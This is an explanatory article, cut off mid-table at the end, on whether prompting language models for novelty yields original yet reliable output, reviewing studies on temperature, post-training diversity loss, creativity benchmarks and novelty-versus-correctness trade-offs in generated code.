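# Is novelty from language models reliable? Prompts for originality, overconfidence, and AI-written code in small codebases

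## What do novel, interesting and reliable mean for a model's output?

A language model is a program that writes text, including code, by predicting one small piece at a time. People often add a novelty prompt, which is an instruction such as "be original" or "find a creative solution". This may produce good ideas that the model would otherwise seldom offer, but it may also produce wrong answers and code that does not run, and someone then has to find the mistakes. The balance matters most to people who act on the output, such as a programmer who maintains a small program with a model's help. Experiments on novelty prompts are hard to compare, partly because "novel", "interesting" and "reliable" each have several meanings, which researchers measure differently.

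### How a model arrives at an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same request can produce different answers.

The prompt, the text the user supplies, changes the model's probabilities. Temperature is a numerical setting that adjusts those probabilities before a token is drawn. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first is four times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, sixteen times at 0.5 and twice at 2. A high temperature makes rare tokens more likely, whether they are apt or senseless. In *Beyond Memorization*,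 Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature of OLMo-7B, a small open model, between 0.5 and 2.0 on stories, poetry and practical puzzles. As the temperature rose, the wording moved steadily further from the training data, but past a certain temperature, which differed by task, the loss of quality outweighed the gain in novelty.

Many newer models no longer let users adjust the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Much the same is true of most of OpenAI's reasoning models, according to a table that users shared in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Users of these models can therefore influence the output mainly through the wording of the prompt.

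The lever works against a pull toward the familiar. Developers first train a base model on a vast body of text. In post-training they then show it sample answers and adjust it toward the answers that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters' own taste narrows the result. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, each pair answering the same prompt and scoring equally on correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. The model of ratings in *Verbalized Sampling* is, leaving out a noise term,

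r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x).

Here r_true is the real merit of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the base model's probability for that answer, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimates of α were 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. Suppose a developer trains for high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the base model. The best achievable policy is then proportional to π_ref^γ · exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β. Where many answers have equal merit, as with jokes, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. With γ = 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The effect is similar to lowering the sampling temperature, but it comes from training. In the paper's illustration, five requests for a joke about coffee all return the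 same pun about getting "mugged".

Studies disagree on whether raters' taste is the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's outputs on 15 tasks after each stage of post-training. The version that learned to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in the first stage, when it learned to imitate answers from two other models, before any preference data was used. A version with more mixed training data lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in the preference stage. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement.

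Some of the lost variety was only variety among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so most of the variety lost there was among incorrect programs. But 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise formatting instructions.

### New compared with what?

Originality is how far an output differs from some reference set, and the choice of set can decide whether the output counts as original. Most later work uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between psychological and historical creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is valuable and new to the person who had it, and historically creative if, in addition, nobody has had it before. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the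 example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first.

One way to apply "new to the one who had it" to a language model is to compare its outputs with its training text. Padmakumar and colleagues measure the share of four-, five- and six-word runs in the output that do not occur in the training text. This requires a model whose training data can be searched. The result also depends on the length of the run, since nearly all shorter runs appear in the data and nearly all longer ones do not. An old idea expressed in new words also scores as new.

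Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, instead use a model's answers to the same prompt as the reference set, and score a new answer by its average distance from them. They set historical novelty aside because it is nearly impossible to confirm outside a narrow class of problems, such as open conjectures in mathematics. They add that an idea a model has not met before is increasingly likely to be new to everyone, because developers train models on more and more of what people have written. That second reason does not quite fit their measure, because an answer can be far from a model's usual answers and still appear in many textbooks that the model trained on.

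Users have their own reference sets. A programmer who has never heard of a Bloom filter (a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set) may benefit from a suggestion to use one, though computer scientists have known the technique since 1970. The existing program is another reference set, and novelty relative to it can be a defect, as when a model adds a second way of handling dates to a program that already has one.

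A dispute over sameness shows how much hangs on the comparison. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that language models had converged into an "Artificial Hivemind", citing metaphors about time as their leading example. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them. That looks like collapse. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to compare. (Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot and suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.)

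The earlier paper also treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence; answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

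### Original, good and interesting

Novelty alone is easy to produce. Boden observed in 2009 that a computer could combine familiar concepts in new ways "until kingdom come", and that the hard part was pruning them so that many were worth having. The standard definition of creativity, which Runco and Jaeger set out in a 2012 article, requires both originality and effectiveness. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), Simonton describes some version of this pair as by far the most common definition in the field. He argues for a third criterion, surprise, modeled on the patent rule that an invention must not be obvious.

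Kim and Runco acknowledge in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that it is hard to combine two criteria into one score. If an output scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality, its plain average is 0.5, the same as that of an output that scores 0.5 on both. Averaging can therefore rate near-gibberish as highly as a decent idea. The harmonic mean, which Padmakumar and colleagues use, gives the first output 0.18. For code, a threshold often makes more sense than any average, since a program that fails half its tests is rarely half useful. Below, "useful originality" means output that is original and good enough for its purpose, which for code means at least that it works.

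"Interesting" is a looser word for a judgement that mixes novelty, value and learnability, meaning whether the intended learner can learn from the thing. Its use as an instruction to models goes back at least to *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which chose practice tasks for software agents in simulated worlds. Earlier systems had used fixed formulas for novelty, which agents could satisfy with endless trivial variations. *OMNI* instead asked GPT-3, and later GPT-4, which tasks a person would find interesting, with a prompt that set the goal of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". It used "interesting" to mean roughly worthwhile and sufficiently novel, and measured learnability separately, by how fast the agent's success rate on each task was changing.

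One test mixed 15 interesting tasks with 1,023 extremely hard ones and 90 boring ones, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three. Whenever the language model judged a task boring, the system cut that task's selection weight to a thousandth of its former value. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), had a model compare each newly written task with the most similar ones in an archive before judging whether it was interesting. Later systems, including the automated research program The AI Scientist, asked models to rate their own ideas in similar terms.

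The model in OMNI only selected what to attempt, and the results in the simulated world determined whether the attempt had succeeded. Someone who types "make it interesting" into a chat window uses the same instruction without the measured success rates, and usually without the archive.

### Correct, reliable, calibrated

An output is correct if it does what the task requires. Reliability is how often the same model gets the same task right over repeated attempts. A model can be able to produce a correct output without doing so reliably. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% in one attempt and the version trained to reason solved 93%. With sixteen attempts per problem, every version produced at least one right answer for 94% to 97% of the problems. Researchers therefore report separate figures for succeeding at least once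 in k attempts (pass@k) and for succeeding every time (pass^k).

Variety between attempts is useful in itself. On HumanEval, the reasoning version scored 87.7% with a single attempt, compared with 81.2% for the version with more mixed training data. With sixteen attempts, the reasoning version scored 95.7% and the mixed-data version 98.2%. Extra attempts help less when they repeat the same solution. But the higher score helps only someone who can tell which of the sixteen programs works. Agreement between attempts is a poor substitute for that ability. On questions built around common misconceptions, taking the majority answer made every version less accurate because the attempts converged on the misconception.

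Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its actual rate of success. If a model gives 90% confidence that each of ten functions works, and six of them do, it is overconfident. If it had given 60%, it would have been well calibrated. The code would have been just as unreliable, but the user would have known how much to check.

Checking is easier in a small codebase, meaning a program small enough for one person to know or for a model to read mostly at once. Studies use different size limits. A script of two hundred lines counts as small by any definition, and an application of ten thousand lines, or very roughly a hundred thousand tokens, might also count.

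### An invented example

In this made-up example, a programmer asks a model 100 times for a way to speed up a small program, first with a plain prompt and then with a novelty prompt.

| | Plain prompt | Novelty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Original | 10 | 40 |
| Original and working | 8 | 12 |
| Original and failing | 2 | 28 |
| Originals checked per useful one | 1.25 | 3.3 |

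The novelty prompt raised the number of useful original outputs from 8 to 12, and the number of original outputs that failed from 2 to 28. Someone could therefore correctly report either that the prompt produced more useful originality or that it mostly produced mistakes.

Which of them matters depends on how much time checking takes. The novelty prompt yields 4 more useful originals but requires 30 more checks, so it is worthwhile if each extra useful original saves more time than 7.5 checks take. That is seven and a half minutes if an automatic test takes a minute, and fifteen hours if a colleague needs two hours to review each idea. If the programmer has time for only ten checks, the plain prompt is much better, with 8 useful originals against an expected 3.

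These calculations assume that checking catches every failure. If it misses one in ten, an average of 0.2 faulty programs get through with the plain prompt and 2.8 with the novelty prompt. The calculations should then also include the damage those programs do.

The programmer could also keep the plain prompt and run it 150 times. At the same rates, that would give 15 original outputs, 12 of which work. This matches the novelty prompt's yield with 15 outputs to check instead of 40. But the 12 have to differ from one another, and if post-training has narrowed the model's range of outputs, the extra 50 attempts may well produce only repeats.

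## Does asking for novelty make output more original, and does quality suffer?

On open-ended tasks such as stories, poems and lists of ideas, asking for novelty usually makes the output somewhat more original. In the small models that researchers have studied most closely, quality tends to fall, and on practical problems the prompt can lower both originality and quality. Recent large models seem to lose less quality, but most of the scores behind that finding give little or no weight to whether the output is true.

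### Asking a small model for novelty

In one of the few direct tests, Padmakumar and colleagues gave OLMo-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of OLMo-7B, 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to order, and solving a household problem with a few odd objects. The model answered each prompt first as written, then with an added instruction to reason before answering and produce rare, high-quality output. GPT-4o scored the quality of the outputs, and its scores correlated moderately with those of human raters (0.53 to 0.62).

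| Task | Quality, plain prompt | Quality, novelty prompt | Originality, plain prompt | Originality, novelty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Poetry | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Tool use | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.781 | 0.774 |

Quality and originality are both scored from 0 to 1, and originality is the share of six-word sequences that are new. Asking for novelty lowered quality on all three tasks. Originality rose slightly on stories and poetry but fell on tool use, the only task in which the answer has to solve a problem. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the prompt led to degenerate answers on that task. The harmonic mean of the two scores rose by less than 0.01 on stories and poetry when they counted five-word sequences.

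In this experiment, novelty prompts lowered the average combined score of the best tenth of outputs on all three tasks. In poetry, measured on four-word runs, it fell from 0.831 to 0.732. These results don't support the argument, often made for novelty prompts, that a few brilliant outputs make up for many bad ones.

If we plot quality against originality for every method of getting text out of a model, the originality-quality frontier is the edge of the plot, where a method can gain on one only by losing on the other. The novelty prompt moved OLMo-7B-Instruct along the frontier on stories and poetry, and back inside it on tool use. Denial prompting, which bans ideas the model has already used, had much the same effect. Post-training instead pushed the frontier outward. On poetry, the post-trained model beat the base model on both quality (0.617 against 0.394) and originality (0.866 against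 0.569). This is compatible with the loss of variety that other researchers find after post-training, because a model's answers can resemble one another and still be far from anything in its training text.

Showing the model novel examples worked better than asking for novelty. The base model needs a few sample answers before it can do these tasks at all, and Padmakumar and colleagues tried drawing those samples from the most novel tenth of a pool instead of at random. In poetry, quality rose from 0.394 to 0.409 and originality from 0.569 to 0.614. Both also rose on tool use. The gains are small, and the comparison with asking is only rough because they come from a different version of the model.

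Raising the temperature also makes output more original but lowers its quality, and the trade-off soon becomes unfavorable. The combined score is the harmonic mean of quality (Q) and originality (O), 2QO/(Q + O), so a small gain in originality raises it (Q/O)² times as much as an equal gain in quality. At a temperature of 1, the base model scored 0.766 for quality on stories and 0.374 for originality in five-word runs, so one point of originality makes up for about four points of lost quality. If originality rises to 0.8 and quality drops to 0.4, one point of originality makes up for only a quarter of a point. Quality probably also falls faster as the temperature rises, because the model has to continue from whatever rare word the software has just drawn. The combined score can keep rising for a while after quality starts to fall, so anyone who needs the output to work should look at quality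 separately.

### Stronger wording and newer models

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, compared standard and creative instructions on a wider set of models. They used one divergent task (writing short stories), which has no single right answer, and one convergent task (competitive programming), which has checkable answers. With creative instructions, every model's creativity score rose on the stories. On the programming task, most models' scores rose, but the score of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell.

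The story result is weaker than it looks. The published instruction is to avoid clichés and include one non-obvious turn, and the model judge awards points for going beyond clichés and for unexpected developments. A model that follows the instruction will therefore score higher almost automatically, whether or not readers like the story more.

A model's creativity score for programming can rise even when fewer of its programs work, because the score averages three parts: the share of programs that work, the number of different working solutions, and "surprise", which is one minus the model's stated confidence in its correct answers. The model therefore also gets credit for being unsure of answers that are right. He and colleagues illustrate the decline in QwQ-32B's score with a puzzle about a string that doubles in length at each step. The model found the requested letter by repeated halving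 when it had no creative instruction. When given the instruction, it built the whole string, and the program failed. He and colleagues blame a pull toward non-obvious constructions, but building the string is the more obvious approach, and one example is not enough to establish why the score fell.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) varied the wording more systematically in a much larger experiment, reported in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models a standard psychological test of idea generation, which asks for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and ran each one 100 times on each model in December 2025, which produced 12,000 lists and more than half a million ideas. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

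The repeated runs made it possible to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, the model for 41%, and differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. The remaining 12% came from particular models responding unusually well or badly to particular prompts. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation and differences between runs for 34%.

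A creative persona prompt, which begins "You are the most creative person on the planet", produced the most original lists. It raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.89 but shortened the average list from 57.6 ideas to 20.5. The plain prompt's lists were nearly three times as long, so they may contain just as many highly original ideas, but the averages don't show whether they do. Another prompt told the model to treat the bottle as raw material and to think across art, survival, education and science fiction. It scored 3.88, with 55.4 ideas per list. An instruction to avoid generic ideas scored 3.81, with 24.3 ideas per list. Asking the model to think step by step made no difference to originality.

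The persona's effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 rose from 3.52 to 4.39 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.50 to 4.26, while Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 3.39 to 3.51. Chance cannot explain the gains in the models that responded. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average under the plain prompt had a standard deviation of 0.06 from run to run, so the persona raised it by more than twelve standard deviations. Running the same prompt again, as Haase and colleagues suggest a dissatisfied user might, could produce a better single idea or a longer list, but almost never a list as original on average as the persona's.

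Nearly every version of the prompt, including the plain one, ended by asking for "original and creative ideas", so the experiment compares mild novelty prompts with strong ones and has no condition without any. Although Haase and colleagues call originality "output quality", nobody checked whether any of the uses would work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording can raise originality in recent models, but almost no evidence about whether quality suffers.

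### Unusual, but the same every time

A prompt can make each answer more unusual and still produce the same unusual answer every time. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured this sameness with 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models, at a temperature of 1, and counted how many were really different.

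They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The same story with new character names did not count as a second answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them to label the rest of the data. The resulting counts are approximate, because on the other 100 pairs the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, and 71% according to the appendix.

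Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers shown in the paper. Eight people at the researchers' institution named eight different cars.

Variety alone was no guarantee of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues combined it with quality by imagining a user who looks at one answer after another and has an 80% chance of asking for the next each time. The score for k answers is

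utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i,

where p is 0.8, u_i is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, had the most variety, with 6.74 different answers in ten, but its utility was only 2.81. GPT-4o scored 3.27 with fewer than half as many different answers, because they were better. The highest utility, 4.63, came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, which had 5.66 different answers of reasonable quality.

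Zhang and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro by changing the prompts. An instruction that began "You are a producer of unique answers" helped only slightly, as did rephrasing the question each time. When they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded the writers in utility.

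The likely reason is that an answer is unique only in comparison with other answers, and in a fresh conversation the model has no record of its answers to other people. It gives the most probable response to a request for something unique, which can be just as repetitive as the ordinary answer. Earlier answers in the same conversation give it something to differ from. For someone looking for several approaches to a problem, "here are the three ideas I already have, give me one that differs from all of them" is a better request than "be original".

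### Training a model to write the prompt

If some wordings work much better than others, a model might learn to write them. Creative priming is based on this idea. Albalak and colleagues tested it with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy, the priming model, reads the user's request and writes a primer, which is short advice on how to think about that request. The other copy receives the request and the primer and writes the answer. Training changes only the priming model.

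In training, the priming model writes eight primers for each request, and the answering model writes eight answers for each primer. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, gives each one a quality score q. The score for a single answer is

c = deviation × σ((q − T)/τ),

where deviation is the answer's average distance in meaning from eight answers that the model gave without a primer. The function σ turns the quality score into a number between 0 and 1, with the halfway point at the threshold T. The primer's reward is the average of c over its eight answers, multiplied by how much those answers differ from one another and from the answers to the other primers. Three further factors check the primers themselves, for instance by penalizing generic advice that would fit any request. Because the factors multiply, a primer that does very badly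 on any of them earns almost nothing. Training then makes the better primers in each group of eight more likely.

The quality factor works like a pass mark. With the experiment's settings (T = −5 and τ = 1), an answer with a quality score of −5 gets half credit, and one with a score of 0 gets more than 99%. Above 0, higher quality adds almost no credit, but greater deviation still adds some.

Albalak and colleagues evaluated the result on the 100 handwritten prompts from *NoveltyBench*, with 64 answers to each. They counted the answers that differed from one another, deviated from the model's usual answers and passed a quality threshold. For comparison, they trained the answering model directly with two other methods, DGRPO and DARLING, which reward good and varied answers. The figures below are for versions that also rewarded deviation.

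| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Deviation (out of 100) | Qualifying different answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No primer | 90.5 | – | – |
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 25.6 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 24.7 | 16.4 |
| Trained primer | 85.7 | 25.0 | 22.8 |

The trained primer gave the most qualifying answers, but quality fell by about five points. Part of its advantage could come from the set-up, since it wrote a new primer for each of the 64 answers while the directly trained models were given the same request 64 times. But the untrained priming model also wrote 64 primers and gave only 4.5 qualifying answers, so most of the gain must come from training. Using more sample answers to train the direct method did not help. When Albalak and colleagues increased the number DGRPO used at each step from 8 to 64, deviation rose from 25.6 to 33.5 and quality fell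 from 77.3 to 69.1.

In the most encouraging result, Albalak and colleagues paired the same trained primer with four larger models that had not taken part in the training: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of different answers rose by a factor of 4.5 to 10, and judged quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%. Without primers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave only 2.8 different answers in 64 attempts, so repetition was still a problem in the 2026 models. With primers it gave 28.5, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. A capable model apparently has many good answers that it seldom gives, and a specific suggestion can bring them out without the loss seen in the small model.

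Albalak and colleagues conclude that the primer learns a creative process and does not supply the ideas, but their own example makes this doubtful. The request was to describe the first thing a time traveler notices. The primer's advice was to focus on one object that should not exist in the era, with a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light as an illustration. The answer described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal in it. In that case, at least, much of the idea came from the primer. The user still gets a more original answer, but the improvement may come more from having 64 different starting points than from a general creative skill.

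Another approach restores variety by training the model further. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) generated 12,000 texts by switching between a base model and its post-trained version. The base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the post-trained model supplied most of the rest. They marked the base model's words with special tags and trained the post-trained model on these texts, so that it learned when to write more freely. Human raters found the resulting model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of comparisons.

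### What the quality scores leave out

Sahu and colleagues say that these gains came without a loss of quality, and one of their measures mostly supports this. A reward model trained on judgements of writing rated the new version higher for four of the five models they tested. But when a model judge scored separate aspects of the same stories' quality, all five models got lower marks for coherence and for relevance to the prompt. Qwen2.5 32B's relevance score, for example, dropped from 4.91 to 4.31 out of 5.

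Factual errors are a more serious gap. A reward model gives one number for how much people would probably like an answer. A detected mistake may lower the score, but the model doesn't measure accuracy separately, so a fluent falsehood can score well. *NoveltyBench* used a reward model for its quality scores, and creative priming used one in training. For the final evaluation, Albalak and colleagues switched to a model judge with six criteria that applied to every prompt: following instructions, coherence, completeness, conciseness, clarity and surprise. These don't include accuracy, although the one to three extra criteria written for each prompt may sometimes cover it. Because they include surprise, an unusual answer can score higher on quality as well as on deviation.

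This matters because some *NoveltyBench* prompts ask for facts, such as the name of a Fields Medal winner. GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of the five answers that the paper prints, which is repetitive but correct. A model asked to say something different could name a distinguished mathematician who never won. That answer would count as different and would also be far from the usual one, so only the quality score could rule it out. The rise in quality that Albalak and colleagues report for the large models is therefore much weaker evidence that the answers are true than that they are clear and well written.

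A high novelty score can't replace the missing check either. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks, from short stories to mathematics and programming, and scored quality, novelty and diversity separately. Novelty scores often had weak or negative correlations with the quality and diversity scores, perhaps partly because each task defines novelty differently. The study compares models rather than prompts, but its results are a reason not to treat one score as a sign of another.

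### Do fewer false statements mean fewer new ideas?

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tests three methods of reducing hallucination, a model's confident false statements, on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers expected these methods to make the models less original, as would happen if originality and error came from the same source. They gave the models programming problems that forbid more and more of the usual techniques, and asked them to write stories that satisfied up to 39 constraints. They measured a program's originality by the share of its techniques that did not appear in a collection of human solutions, and a story's by the variety of its wording.

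The three methods had different effects:

- Chain of verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that would test the draft, answer them and then revise. It raised the scores of most models, typically by 2% to 8%, with a peak of about 12.5% for the smallest Llama model on programming. Mistral 7B hovered around its starting point on the programming problems.
- DoLa, a method that changes how the model picks each word, compares the predictions of the model's later layers with those of an earlier layer and favors words that gained support along the way. It mostly lowered the scores, by up to about 2.5% on programming and by 2% to 8% on stories.
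- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues tried it only on programming, where the changes ranged from −5% to +3% with no clear direction. The documents were mostly tutorials and reference material that did not match the story-like problems well, so this was a poor test of retrieval.

None of the methods changed scores for correctness or for meeting the constraints much. So checking a draft need not make it more conventional, and may even make it more original, perhaps because the questions lead the model to consider alternatives to its first attempt. DoLa's effect may have a more mechanical cause. It subtracts the predictions of early layers, and Banerjee and colleagues found that activity in those layers was the best predictor of an original program. When they strengthened the layers most associated with originality and weakened those least associated with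 it, originality rose in Llama and Qwen models without a loss of correctness.

Most of these effects are only a few percent, measured over three runs. The programming score also counts unusual techniques even in programs that fail their tests. The main comparison measures originality but not how many false statements each method removed on the same tasks, so it cannot show how much accuracy is gained for a given loss of originality.

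## What happens when a model is asked for novel or better code?

Code is a better test of novelty than prose because researchers can run it. A model judge may give a high rating to a story that readers find boring, but a program that prints the wrong number has failed, however clever its approach. Contest websites also keep many people's solutions to the same problem, so researchers can compare a model's solution with them to judge its originality. However, tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, and a program can pass them all and still be slow or hard to maintain.

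Pushing a model away from its usual solution has generally made its programs more unusual and less often correct. Some prompts improved both novelty and correctness, but researchers found them by trying many wordings and measuring the results. Most of the evidence is indirect. A study by He and colleagues compared creative with standard instructions, but other researchers forced novelty with bans or unusual tasks, and programmers running informal experiments mostly asked for "better" code.

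### Banning the usual solution

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced denial prompting in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* and applied it to 199 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved a problem and then listed the techniques in its program, such as loops, recursion or sorting. The researchers' software added a ban on one of these, picked at random, to the problem statement and asked GPT-4 to try again. It did this up to five times, keeping the earlier bans each time. For one puzzle about points on a plane, the bans were on for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples (fixed groups of values), in that order. The researchers then gave eight models the problems with their bans, a collection called NeoCoder.

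Each program gets two scores. Convergent creativity, c, is 1 if the program passes all its tests and uses no banned technique, and 0 otherwise. Divergent creativity, d, is the share of the program's techniques that appear in none of 30 correct human solutions to the same problem. The combined score, NeoGauge, is the average of c × d over all problems, so a program adds to it only if it is both valid and new.

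Take a made-up task: add up the squares of a list of numbers. A model would probably start with a loop.

```python
def total(xs):
    result = 0
    for x in xs:
        result += x * x
    return result
```

This program works, so c = 1. But people use loops for this task too, so d = 0 and the product is 0. If for loops are banned, the model might use recursion, in which a function calls itself.

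```python
def total(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    return xs[0] ** 2 + total(xs[1:])
```

If some of the human solutions contain an if statement but none uses recursion, one of this program's two techniques is new, so d and the product are both 1/2. If the model omits the two lines that handle an empty list, recursion is the only technique left and d rises to 1. But the program then crashes on every input, so the product is 0. A measure of novelty alone would rank this broken program above the working one.

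Even the working version is worse than the loop for most purposes. By default, Python stops a function that calls itself more than about a thousand times, so this version fails on long lists, and tests with short lists would not reveal the problem.

GPT-4 had the best results of the eight models:

| Bans | Valid programs | New techniques, all programs | NeoGauge | New techniques, valid programs |
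|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | – |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% | – |

The last column is NeoGauge divided by the share of valid programs. One ban cut the number of valid programs from 32 to 16 but nearly tripled the share of new techniques in them. As a result, NeoGauge rose slightly. Further bans lowered it, and no valid programs remained after the fourth. The 31% figure is based on just three programs.

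These rates are out of date, because Lu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, which solved only a sixth of these easy problems without any bans. Current models would probably handle more bans before failing.

The design also makes a trade-off between novelty and correctness more likely to appear. The people who wrote the human solutions had no bans to obey, so obeying one will often introduce something new into a program. Nobody checked that every problem could still be solved under the bans. Lu and colleagues argue that the models lacked creativity, because many human solutions obeyed the first few bans. But after three bans hardly any did, so some of the later failures may have been unavoidable.

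Another experiment in the same paper had a small model, CodeGemma-7B, explore many partial programs, with test results determining which to continue. Without any bans, this search raised the share of valid programs from 1.5% to 12.1% and the share using new techniques from 5.2% to 13.0%. But NeoGauge reached only 0.8%, so new techniques appeared in about 7% of the valid programs and about 14% of the failures.

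### Unusual tasks with a known solution

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids impossible bans by keeping only those that a model has managed to satisfy. Each of its 551 exploration tasks starts from a solved problem. A model studies the solution and bans its method, and a solver gets a few attempts to solve the problem without that method. Each time the solver succeeds, the ban stays and another is added, until the solver fails.

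In one of these tasks, a program must find the largest number of hamburgers someone can make with a given recipe, stock of ingredients and budget. The cost never falls as the number rises, so the standard method is binary search, which tests a number in the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. The task forbids binary search, so a model's solution calculated how many hamburgers it could make without buying anything and started a different search from there. This is new compared with the standard solution, but a programmer who could use binary search would have little reason to prefer it.

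The 1,308 combination tasks reward a more useful kind of novelty. To create each task, a model merges code from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms, into one program. Software runs the program to check that it works and to record the correct outputs. The model then writes a problem that the program solves. Three people checked a sample of 300 tasks of both types and judged 89.1% valid.

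The creativity score is again an average of quality times novelty. Quality means that the program works. Novelty is the program's distance from a reference solution. Part of that distance is the difference in meaning, as represented by a model trained on code, and part comes from the four-character sequences that the two do not share. The reference is a solution written without the ban for exploration tasks, and the set of programs that were combined for combination tasks.

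Wang and colleagues tested six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models wrote more programs that worked, but average novelty stayed level or fell, so the creativity score rose mainly because of correctness. Wang and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that large models produce more standard solutions because they fit the common patterns in their training data more closely.

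At least part of the drop in novelty has a simpler explanation. The novelty average includes programs that fail, and a muddled program can easily be far from the reference. As a model improves and stops writing muddled programs, average novelty can fall even if its working programs are as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar on HumanEval, where most of the variety lost in post-training had been among wrong answers.

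The closest thing in *CreativeBench* to a test of prompts is a comparison between a plain prompt and prompts that an evolutionary search had improved. The search, a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has a model alter many candidate prompts and builds on those that score well. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, are averages over ten runs:

| Task | Prompt | Working programs | Novelty, all programs | Creativity score | Novelty, working programs |
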